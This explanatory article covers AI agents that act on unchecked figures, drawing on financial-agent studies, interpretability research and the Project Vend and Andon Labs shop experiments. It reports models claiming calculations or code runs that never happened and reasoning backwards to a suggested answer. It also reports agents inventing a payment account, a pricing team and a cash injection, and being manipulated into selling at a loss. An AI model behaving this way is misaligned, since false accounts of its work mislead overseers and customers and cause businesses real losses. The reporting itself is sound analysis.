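# AI agents that act on numbers nobody has checked: business losses, error detection and governance

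## What is an unverified numerical claim, and when does an agent act on one?

An unverified numerical claim is a figure that a person or system acts on before anyone has confirmed its inputs, formula and arithmetic. The figure can be a price, a quantity, a balance, a rate or a forecast, and it may be correct. A shopkeeper who quotes a price from memory has made an unverified claim even if the price is right, and the customer cannot tell whether the shopkeeper checked it.

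People have always done business on such figures, but businesses now let software state them and act on them. A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, with each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. It learns which continuations are likely from a very large body of writing. For the facts of a particular job, such as this week's price list, it depends on its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. An agent is a language model that can also take actions through other software, with little or no human input at each step. It does this through tool calls, in which the model writes a request and a calculator, database, email program or payment system carries it out and returns the result. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the deployment of agents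 rose sharply in 2025, and agents differ from earlier generative models in that they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

### From source to action

In an invented example, a small shop sells engraved metal cubes and lets an agent answer its customers. One customer asks for a price on 40 cubes, and the agent quotes $45 each. The supplier charges the shop $52 a cube, shipping adds $6 a cube, and the payment company keeps 3% of the customer's payment.

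For a sound quote, the agent would start with three sources, the supplier's current price list, the carrier's rate and the payment company's terms, and take its inputs of $52, $6 and 3% from them. It would then need a formula. The fee is a share of the price, not of the cost, so the shop keeps 97% of the price P and breaks even when 0.97 × P = 52 + 6. The arithmetic gives P = 58 / 0.97, or about $59.79. The agent would then decide what to charge, say $68 to include a margin, and act by sending the quote.

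At a price of $45, the fee is $1.35, so each cube costs the shop $59.35 and sells at a loss of $14.35. The loss on 40 cubes is $574. The order totals give the same result, since the customer pays $1,800, the payment company keeps $54, and the supplier and carrier together charge $2,320.

A figure's provenance is the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. A bare "$45 each" has none. Provenance matters because any stage can fail even when every later stage works correctly, and the failure can also come after the arithmetic. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from agents working on financial questions. One agent, asked how Citibank's pension expense responds to lower rates, correctly computed −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported a $6 million increase. Another found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fall due after more than five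 years, called this the majority, and drew a reassuring conclusion about the company's near-term cash needs.

### Five faults in one quote

In the simplest case, the agent writes $45 because that looks like the price of an engraved cube, without opening a price list or applying a formula. A language model can always produce a likely number.

A wrong or invented input can lead to the same quote. Suppose the agent does open the price list but takes $37.65 from the row above, which is for the plain cube without engraving. Then the quote is (37.65 + 6) / 0.97 = $45.00. The formula and the division are both right. Similar errors happen in practice. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that a model analysed Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel-technology company, using the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG, a German staffing firm.

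When the formula is wrong, the agent combines correct inputs incorrectly. If it leaves out shipping, it gets 52 / 0.97 = $53.61, and the shop loses the missing $6 on every cube, or $240 on the order. A subtler error is to add 3% to the cost instead of allowing for 3% of the price, which gives $59.74, about five cents too low per cube and roughly $2 on the order. Both are formula errors, so the kind of fault is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

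An agent can read a number correctly but mistake its unit or period. If the supplier lists the cubes at $624 a dozen and the agent takes this for the price of one, it quotes $649.48 and the customer goes elsewhere. If it instead reads $52 each as $52 a dozen, it quotes $10.65, which the customer accepts at once, and the mistake costs the shop about $1,907. One agent in the set that Guan and colleagues studied mistook the period. It was asked whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, and it compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

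The last fault is an out-of-date balance or price. For example, the supplier may have charged $46 until last month, and the agent still uses the old list, so it calculates (46 + 6) / 0.97 = $53.61. Similarly, a bank balance read in the morning is out of date once a payment leaves at noon. This fault is hard to spot because the source is genuine and contains the figure, so anyone who checks the quote against the agent's own copy of the list will find that it matches. Catching it takes an independent check, meaning one that gets its inputs from a different source than the agent did.

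The stale list and the missing shipping both give $53.61, and the plain-cube price and the guess both give $45. Since different faults can produce the same number, nobody can identify the fault from the number alone. This is the practical reason to record where each number came from.

### Estimates and guesses

An agent can still give approximate figures if it makes clear that they are approximate. "Probably around $60 each, but I haven't confirmed the shipping rate" is an honest estimate because it tells the reader that the figure is rough and which part is uncertain. An agent that writes "$45.00 each, including shipping and fees" without looking anything up presents a guess as a calculation, and the two decimal places add false precision. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* lists this failure, turning ambiguous evidence into precise numerical claims, as "overconfident summation."

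*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal for displaying numbers from language models, draws the distinction more strictly. Software outside the model compares each number with a record in a trusted source and marks it as verified only if the two match under a rule fixed in advance. The paper's running example is Philippine economic growth in 2024, officially 5.7%. If the model writes 6%, the number fails under a rule that requires an exact match but passes under one that allows rounding to a whole number. Another rule accepts a looser match, but only where the text contains a word like "about". If the model writes 5.7% without linking it to a record, the number stays unverified even though it is correct, because a reader who can't see the link would have to trust the model.

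Whether an estimate is good enough to act on depends on the decision, even if the estimate is honestly labeled. If the break-even price is "about $60, give or take $5", the shop can safely ask $68 but could lose money at $62.

### Right arithmetic, wrong calculation

Redoing a calculation catches arithmetic errors but doesn't show whether it was the right calculation. In the cube quote built on the plain-cube price, 43.65 / 0.97 is 45 every time, so repeating the division doesn't reveal the mistake. Finding it requires knowing what the question was and where the inputs should have come from. Published lists of errors sometimes fail to separate the two kinds of mistake. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of how well models analyse company filings, puts wrong formulas and wrong arithmetic under one heading.

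In one of the clearest real examples, an agent was asked how significant the Resource Industries segment was to Caterpillar, the machinery maker. It divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The benchmark's expected answer was 17.5%, which comes from dividing by the revenue of the reportable segments instead. The agent had retrieved both denominators, and its arithmetic was correct.

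Of the 190 wrong answers, Guan and colleagues attributed 145 (76%) to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 (17%) to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only two to errors in arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. A language model assigned these labels in a single call and no person validated them, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026), which tests whether agents can construct financial indicators from start to finish, reports a similar pattern. In a sample of 300 failed cases, the first error was in the data 87.7% of the time, including wrong time windows (10.2%) and incorrect unit conversions (7.6%). Another 8.6% of cases began with a formula error, often a small substitution such as using a closing balance instead of the average of the opening and closing balances, and 2.6% began with a calculation error. Both studies count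 only the earliest error in each case, so they miss arithmetic errors made on data that was already wrong, and the true share of arithmetic errors is probably somewhat higher.

Whether bad inputs or bad formulas cause more errors seems to depend on the task. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), where models answered questions about card agreements, 70% of the analysed errors came from applying the wrong formula or contractual rule, and 14% from calculation, mostly mistakes in arithmetic or counting days. The models had often found the relevant wording in the agreement but misapplied it. An agent that has to search through filings will probably fail first at the search, and is more likely to fail at the formula when the right passage is easy to find. Arithmetic was the smaller problem in all three studies.

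Better AI models may not change this much. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets. On the harder tasks, the workbooks were still complete and structurally sound, but the financial models in them were more often wrong. The stronger agents, from the Claude and GPT families, failed on fewer tasks, but 85% of their erroneous attempts came from misreading the task or lacking professional judgment, meaning they didn't follow a practice an expert would apply by default. The share was 52% for the weaker agents, and most of their other failures came from errors in building or delivering the model. So as agents improve, a larger share of their wrong figures comes from correct calculations that don't fit the task.

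### An older example: the London Whale

People make these errors too, and JPMorgan Chase had one in a risk model in 2012. A trader whom the press called the London Whale had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers default, and the trades lost the bank at least $6.2 billion that year. The bank estimated how much the portfolio could lose in bad conditions with a new value-at-risk model, which ran on Excel spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) announced the release of the bank's own task force report on January 16, 2013. Kwak (2013), in *The Importance of Excel*, quotes the report's description of the error, which says that after subtracting the old rate from the new one, the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead of their average". An average of two numbers is half their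 sum, so Excel correctly calculated a wrong formula and every measured change came out half as large as it should have. If a rate moves from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum. The report says this likely halved the measured volatility and lowered the value-at-risk, and Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, gives the same account for actuaries. The model also carried over the prices of some thinly traded positions unchanged from one day to the next, which made them look less volatile than they were. An internal review group noticed the manual copying before the model was used but approved it anyway, asking the model's owners to automate the process, which they did not do. Kwak argues that if the error had doubled the measured risk, the traders would have hit their limits and someone would have looked for the cause, whereas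 an error that permits larger bets gives nobody a reason to look. The same applies to the cube quotes, since the customer refuses to pay $649.48 but gladly pays $10.65.

### When the author of the figure can also act

Many people could have questioned the faulty spreadsheet before the bank lost money. They didn't, so having people involved doesn't guarantee that an error will be caught, but it does give them a chance to catch it. When the shop's agent drafts a quote and leaves it for the owner, the $45 is still only a claim, and an owner who remembers paying $52 will stop it. When the same agent can send email, it acts on the figure when it makes the tool call, and the customer has the price in writing a second later. An agent can also act on a figure without stating it, such as when it declines to reorder stock because it believes there are 200 cubes on the shelf.

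The software that receives the agent's call offers little protection. A payment system will typically check that the amount is a valid number and that the account can cover it, but not that the amount is owed. Once the agent has written $45 into the order database, anyone who later looks up the price will find it in a company record, where it appears to have a source. A fault in the agent's method also repeats in every quote the agent sends until someone notices, which is one way agents running real shops have lost money.

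Singapore's government addressed this kind of risk in a framework for agents that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced on January 22, 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the agency behind the framework said that agents can update customer databases and process payments without direct human intervention, and warned of unauthorised or erroneous actions. The $45 quote was an erroneous action. The shop had authorised the agent to send quotes, so a control that checks only the agent's permission would let the quote through. Guan and colleagues start from an architecture with three separate steps: an agent proposes a figure, something independent of the agent certifies it, and a further step authorises its use only after certification. In the shop, this could be a short program that fetches the supplier's current price itself, calculates the $59.79, and holds back any quote below it.

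## Why do models state numbers they have not calculated, and does a calculator solve it?

In the simplest version of the shop's bad quote, the $45 didn't come from a price list or a formula. This can happen even when all the software works as intended, because a language model writes numbers the same way it writes words. It handles text in tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "40 engraved cubes would cost you", nearly all the probability falls on tokens that begin a price, because prices follow such words in the training text. So a price will probably appear whether or not the model has anything to base it on.

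When a model writes a number this way, it may be reproducing an answer it has seen often, as with 7 × 8, but it may also have calculated the answer. It can do this internally, on the way to the probabilities, or by writing out intermediate steps, which then become part of the text it works from. Writing out the steps can determine whether the answer is right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell how the model produced it.

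### How a model adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to observe this process inside one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept, and traced how those features influence one another.

Given 36 + 59, the model ran two computations in parallel instead of adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

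The researchers also tested whether the last-digit feature adds last digits. It was active even where the text contained no written sum, such as in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume dates from 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

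So a model can calculate without showing any work, but its explanation of how it did so is less reliable. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do sums separately, without such text to imitate. If the shop's owner asks the agent how it arrived at $45, it will generate a new explanation, which may describe a sensible method it never used.

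In that case the model did do the addition. Anthropic also gave it a problem that included the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out internally. The model produced a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and Anthropic found no evidence of the calculation. In another version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model's written reasoning matched what it did internally.

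These cases show that a model can write a convincing derivation backwards from its answer, and a reader who checks only whether the steps follow from one another may not notice. They can't tell us how often models invent their working, since there are only a handful, all from one small model, and the researchers chose them because the method worked on them. Anthropic also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the model may have done a calculation that the method missed.

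### Why a guess often pays

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text follow patterns, as spelling does, but others are arbitrary, and nobody can infer a person's birthday from other people's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper's mathematical result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

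*PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that don't exist, cites several earlier studies that similarly found that the rarer a subject is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it. A small supplier's price for engraved cubes is arbitrary and rare. It may not appear in the training text, and if it does, it has probably changed since.

A model can still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to every other question. Post-training, the second stage, in which developers refine how the model responds, could make models more likely to admit when they don't know. The researchers argue that it doesn't do this enough because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct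 answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 30% sure that the supplier charges $52. Under that grading, answering "$52" earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better, as it would even at 1%. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, so that guessing breaks even when the model's confidence equals t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The same guess then earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so "I don't know" scores better. A model that is 80% sure should still answer, because it would earn 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average.

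A business faces penalties like this even if nobody writes them down. In the shop, a sound quote of $68 earns $7.96 a cube after the fee and costs, while a quote of $45 loses $14.35. If those were the only two outcomes and the customer bought either way, guessing would make money on average only if the agent were more than about 64% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalties in general tests on real-world harm, because the harm differs from one use to another, but a single shop can estimate its own.

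Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained something invented. Developers also often train a model against a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models score confident, fluent answers higher because they are trained on ratings from people who prefer such answers.

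This argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much less models would guess if the grading changed. There is only indirect evidence on that. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after later training. OpenAI reported that its 2025 model o3 made more claims than the earlier o1 on a set of questions about people, including more accurate claims and more invented ones. A test that counts only correct answers would score this as an improvement.

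Developers have made some progress against guessing. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar people and subjects switch this default off. The mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people, but when asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. This seems to conflict slightly with the finding that models fabricate most about rare subjects. The two findings could both be true if the risk is greatest for rare facts about familiar names. If that holds for business figures, an agent might be more likely to invent last quarter's revenue for a famous company than for one it has never come across.

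### Calculations that never ran

Some models have claimed to run code when they had no tool for running it. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 without such a tool, and the model repeatedly told users that it had run code. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. In another it gave a large number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

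Transluce suggested a cause specific to reasoning models, which write a long private chain of reasoning before each answer. The software discards that reasoning before the user's next message. When asked how it got a number, the model no longer has the record, but it has been trained to answer questions. That would explain the elaborate excuses better than it explains the original claim.

The public version of o3 could run Python code. This removes one occasion for false claims, but a model that can run code can still report a run that it skipped. The Transluce tests show that a leading model of early 2025 made such false claims, but they did not measure how often the models businesses use now do so. A business can still check an individual case in the log of the software that runs the model's tools, because a real tool call leaves an entry there.

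### Stated odds and real odds

If a model could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong, a business could instruct it to stop and ask in those cases. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models small contracts for programming work. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model could decline a contract, and it had to state its chance of success with each decision.

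Each model received nine contracts in a row, and the researchers ran 512 of these sequences. They mixed tasks that all the original models could solve with tasks that none of them could, so that the chance of success was 50% on every contract. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as if it declined them all. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

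Every model overestimated its chances of success, and still did so at the ninth contract despite its earlier failures. The instructions had told the models to treat failing a contract they had accepted as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer. Its profit rose because it took fewer risks, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

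The losses came from errors in the odds that the models stated. Their decisions made sense given those odds. Each model quite consistently accepted contracts above some level of stated confidence and declined those below it, leaning towards caution.

This is a problem for any rule that relies on the agent's own confidence. Suppose the owner tells the agent to send a quote only when it is at least 75% sure, the threshold that matches the 3-point penalty above. The agent puts its confidence at 90% and sends the quote, expecting to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. If quotes of this kind are right only 60% of the time, the real expectation is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the shop loses on average even though the agent followed the rule. The grading reform that Kalai and colleagues propose has the same problem, because a model must estimate its confidence fairly well before it can compare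 it with a threshold.

Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve during longer tasks, as the models learned more about the work. They had ten models fix bugs in real software and asked them to estimate their odds of success again after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident during the task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

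All of this was programming work, so the same numbers may not hold for prices or stock levels. In the contract experiment, the researchers also switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before stating its odds. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones have since been released. Some current models may well do better, because in a simpler experiment with single tasks, the more capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, though the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

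### Checks that contain no calculation

An agent can also skip the arithmetic when it checks its own work. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked agents to discover a hidden formula. An agent chose values for some variables, saw the result and proposed a formula to explain it. In one run, setting A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave E = 14. To check E = A × B + C × D against this result, an agent only has to substitute the values, which gives 2 + 12 = 14.

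The researchers examined each step of three models' written reasoning. When the models had no worked examples, between 48% and 58% of the steps contained some kind of verification, but only 26% to 39% of those verification steps contained an explicit calculation. When the prompt included three worked examples, the share with a calculation fell to between 10% and 18%. The examples may partly explain the drop. In one printed in the paper, the person who wrote it notes that Z rose from 4 to 5 when Y rose from 7 to 8, and declares that this supports the formula Z = Y − X without putting in the values. Models that imitate this example would also skip the calculation.

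The percentages are weak evidence about the agents a business would use today, because the three models were small open ones from 2024 without tools, and the labelled runs covered only 24 formulas. A model may also have calculated a figure without writing out the sum, as the case of 36 + 59 shows. Calculation errors appeared in roughly 3% of all steps or fewer, so they weren't the main reason the models failed to find the formulas. Still, if an agent writes that it has verified a figure, its owner can't assume that it calculated anything.

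### What running code fixes

One remedy is to have other software do the arithmetic. In 2022 a team led by Luyu Gao at Carnegie Mellon University proposed program-aided language models, in which the model turns a word problem into a short program and an interpreter, the software that runs programs, computes the answer. Many agents now work this way, sending the program in a tool call and writing the reply after they receive the result.

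Suppose the engraving shop owes simple interest on a loan of $12,000 at 8% a year for 90 days, and the contract counts 365 days to the year. The agent writes this program:

```python
principal = 12000
rate = 0.08
days = 90
print(round(principal * rate * days / 365, 2))
```

The interpreter returns 236.71 every time it runs the program. A model that writes the answer directly might swap two digits and give $263.71. The program prevents that mistake but not the faults in the table below. In each of those cases, the interpreter does the arithmetic correctly and reports no error.

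| What the agent got wrong | What the program computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,000 × 0.08 × 90 / 365 | $236.71 |
| Input: used last year's rate of 6% | 12,000 × 0.06 × 90 / 365 | $177.53 |
| Formula: counted 360 days to the year | 12,000 × 0.08 × 90 / 360 | $240.00 |
| Unit: entered 8% as 8 | 12,000 × 8 × 90 / 365 | $23,671.23 |
| Period: treated the yearly rate as monthly | 12,000 × 0.08 × 3 | $2,880.00 |

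Most owners would notice that interest of $23,671.23 on a $12,000 loan is wrong, but few would question $240.00, which is wrong only because of a clause in the contract. The study of credit card agreements found that models tend to make mistakes with clauses like that.

If an agent calculates a total in code but never sets the rate, the program stops with an error message, whereas a written answer can still give a plausible total. But the agent can clear the error by typing in a likely rate, and the program then runs just as it would with the rate from the contract.

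A computer can almost instantly calculate the cosine that Claude 3.5 Haiku could not, but the model still has to know whether the user means radians or degrees. Python treats 23,423 as an angle in radians and returns about 0.755. If the user meant degrees, the right answer is about 0.921.

An agent also has to report the calculator's output correctly. A better calculator would not have helped the agent that computed −6 for Citibank's pension expense and then reported a $6 million increase.

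Arithmetic caused few of the errors in the three studies of wrong answers described earlier, so a perfect calculator would have prevented only a small share of them. Some of the agents may already have been running code. If so, arithmetic would cause a larger share of the errors made by agents that don't run code.

A calculator also doesn't help if the model produces the number itself. In August 2025 Microsoft introduced a COPILOT function for Excel. The function sends a written request and the contents of chosen cells to a language model and puts the response in the sheet. Microsoft advised people not to use it for numerical calculations and to rely on ordinary formulas, such as SUM, wherever they needed accurate or reproducible results. Excel adds up a column without error when someone enters =SUM(B2:B9). If they enter =COPILOT("Add these up", B2:B9) instead, the cell may show a number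 that the language model wrote, and a colleague who looks at the printed sheet can't tell that Excel didn't calculate it.

### But these models prove theorems

The best AI models can certainly do the calculation needed to price a metal cube. In 2026 AI models solved, or helped mathematicians solve, some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But an agent may not do the calculation for a particular quote, and it may not have the right numbers to calculate with.

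Mathematics suits a reasoner unusually well in both respects. The statement of a theorem defines what the solver has to prove, and its terms don't go out of date. A computer can also check a formal proof step by step and reject any step that doesn't follow, so a plausible guess gets no credit, unlike under the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A price quote has neither advantage. Reasoning can't derive this month's supplier price from last month's list, since the supplier can charge whatever it likes. The email program that sends the quote also doesn't check whether the price should be $45 or $68.

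Better reasoning should still help. A stronger model is more likely to realise that it needs the current list, to notice that a price is per dozen, or to read the clause about the 365-day year. In the spreadsheet tests described earlier, the stronger agents failed on fewer tasks. But a model that could derive the break-even formula may still answer a routine customer question without opening the price list, particularly if its training rewarded quick and confident answers. A mathematics test can't show whether it opens the list on every order over several months, so measuring that requires records from agents that have run a shop.

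## What happened when agents set prices and bought stock with real money?

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment was called Project Vend. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a set of tools.

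Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email wholesalers, but its messages went only to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler and sent people to restock the fridge. The shop's full history would not have fit in the agent's context window, so the agent kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow.

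### Metal cubes below cost

An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and other employees then ordered them too. The agent quoted prices without doing any research, so items that could have earned a high margin sold for less than they cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes to sell at a loss.

This is the clearest loss from an unverified numerical claim in the experiment. Anthropic also blames the agent's eagerness to respond to its customers' enthusiasm, which probably contributed. But the agent guessed a price when customers asked for one, without anyone having to trick it. Anthropic published the shop's net value as a chart, without costs and prices for individual cubes, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fall in net value came from underpricing and how much from buying too many.

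The agent also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them questioned this, since "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

If staff also made 99% of the purchases, the discount lowered the average price by almost 25%. At 25% off, an item needs a markup of at least a third to break even, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. The shop earns 60 cents on a drink it buys for $2.40 and sells for $3.00, but loses 15 cents at the staff price of $2.25.

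The employee had given the agent the relevant number, 99%, and checking it would have changed nothing. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The company also names learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase, so the agent may have partly forgotten its own decision.

The shop's other commercial mistakes had a mixture of causes:

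| What happened | Main cause | Would checking a figure have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account that it had invented | Invented detail | Yes, by looking up the account |
| A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind | Weak strategy | Perhaps, since a search would have shown the $85 difference |
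| The agent sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held it for free | Weak strategy | No, a customer had already pointed this out |
| Customers talked the agent into lower prices, and it gave away items that included a tungsten cube | Eagerness to please and manipulation | No, the agent knew that it was charging nothing |

Anthropic's staff tried to get the agent to misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so the shop's losses are a poor estimate of what a shop with ordinary customers would lose.

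### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents at AI companies and similar businesses. Together the machines had taken more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) prints a conversation from one of the machines that shows the numbers message by message.

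The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark wanted nothing in stock, so he asked to buy credit to use later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A second customer, Ben, then asked to buy 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. Ben replied that he meant $50 credits at $1 each and asked the agent to "please do the math correctly". The agent calculated that the 1,000 credits were worth $50,000 and called the sale "an incredible business investment".

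The agent multiplied correctly, so a calculator would not have caught its mistake. It counted the $1,000 it expected to receive but ignored the $50,000 of goods it would owe. Both numbers were in its own message, and subtracting one from the other gives a loss of $49,000. The agent's first answer had misread Ben's offer but protected the shop, and multiplying correctly led it to accept the bad deal.

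The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. It deducted another $13 for his Happy Hour orders and reported a remaining credit of $48,987, which is again correct. On those terms the shop would receive no cash and owe $49,000 before the $13 of orders, so its loss would be the same as if Ben had paid in cash. Yet the agent later told Andon Labs that Ben had provided a "major cash injection". It is unclear from the printed messages whether any cash arrived.

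The $49,000 loss is notional because it counts the credit at face value. The real cost would have depended on what Ben ordered, what the shop paid for it, and whether the shop could supply it. The agent put its account balance at about $1,001, far too little to buy $49,000 of stock.

Another customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added it to the order for $1. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. The agent put the cost of the goods at about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and asked whether it should revise the orders. It eventually cancelled orders made during the Happy Hour. Andon Labs doesn't say what happened to Ben's credit specifically, or how the agent arrived at $493,345.

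Andon Labs presents the episode as a case of poor alignment and terrible business judgment. Eagerness to please and manipulation explain most of it. A customer had persuaded the agent to score people's trust and business value in every message, and it gave Ben 10 out of 10 for both while he was taking the shop's money. But the agent also never compared the $1 Cybertruck price or the $50 credit with any cost. An arithmetic check would not have caught either one. A rule that compares each price with the purchase cost would have stopped the Cybertruck, and the credit too if it treated credit as money owed.

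Andon Labs chose these customers partly because they would attack the agents, usually several times a day at each site, and it accepts that this sacrifices some realism. In one attack, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. This manipulation lost no money because a person still had to approve the purchase.

In another conversation, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, told an Andon Labs employee that a pricing and finance team reviewed every price change. When he asked for the team's names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none, then gave him four. It had invented both the team and the review, so an agent's own account of where its prices come from may be false.

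### Procedures and a lenient boss

The shop did better in the experiment's second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then the business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Some of the changes dealt with unchecked figures. The inventory system now always showed the agent what it had paid for each item. The agent could check prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites, and it could send payment links to collect money before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check price and delivery with its research tools whenever a customer requested a new product, whereas in the first phase it had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date.

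Quoted prices and wait times went up, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts these required procedures among the changes that helped most, and compares them to the checklists that keep human employees from repeating common mistakes. It is plausible that the procedures helped, because looking up costs addresses the step that had failed with the cubes. The higher prices are also what we would expect if the agent had been guessing low.

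Still, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedures. Anthropic also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added software for tracking customers and orders, and gave the sale of clothing and other branded goods to a separate agent. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Some types of cube became profitable, but this was much easier once Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine and could add logos itself. To isolate the effect of the procedures, Anthropic would have had to run the same model with and without the required checks, keeping customers and tools similar.

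Anthropic may have done harm by giving the shopkeeper, Claudius, a second agent as its manager. The manager, called Seymour Cash, set targets, decided on financial requests and told Claudius to price nothing below a 50% margin. If that margin meant half of the selling price, an item that cost $52 would have to sell for at least $104.

Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, and the shop gave away half as many items. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund gives up as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so fewer discounts don't mean the shop gave away less money. Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager.

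The manager provided a second opinion but was hardly an independent check on the shopkeeper. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, and the manager learned about the business partly from the shopkeeper's own reports.

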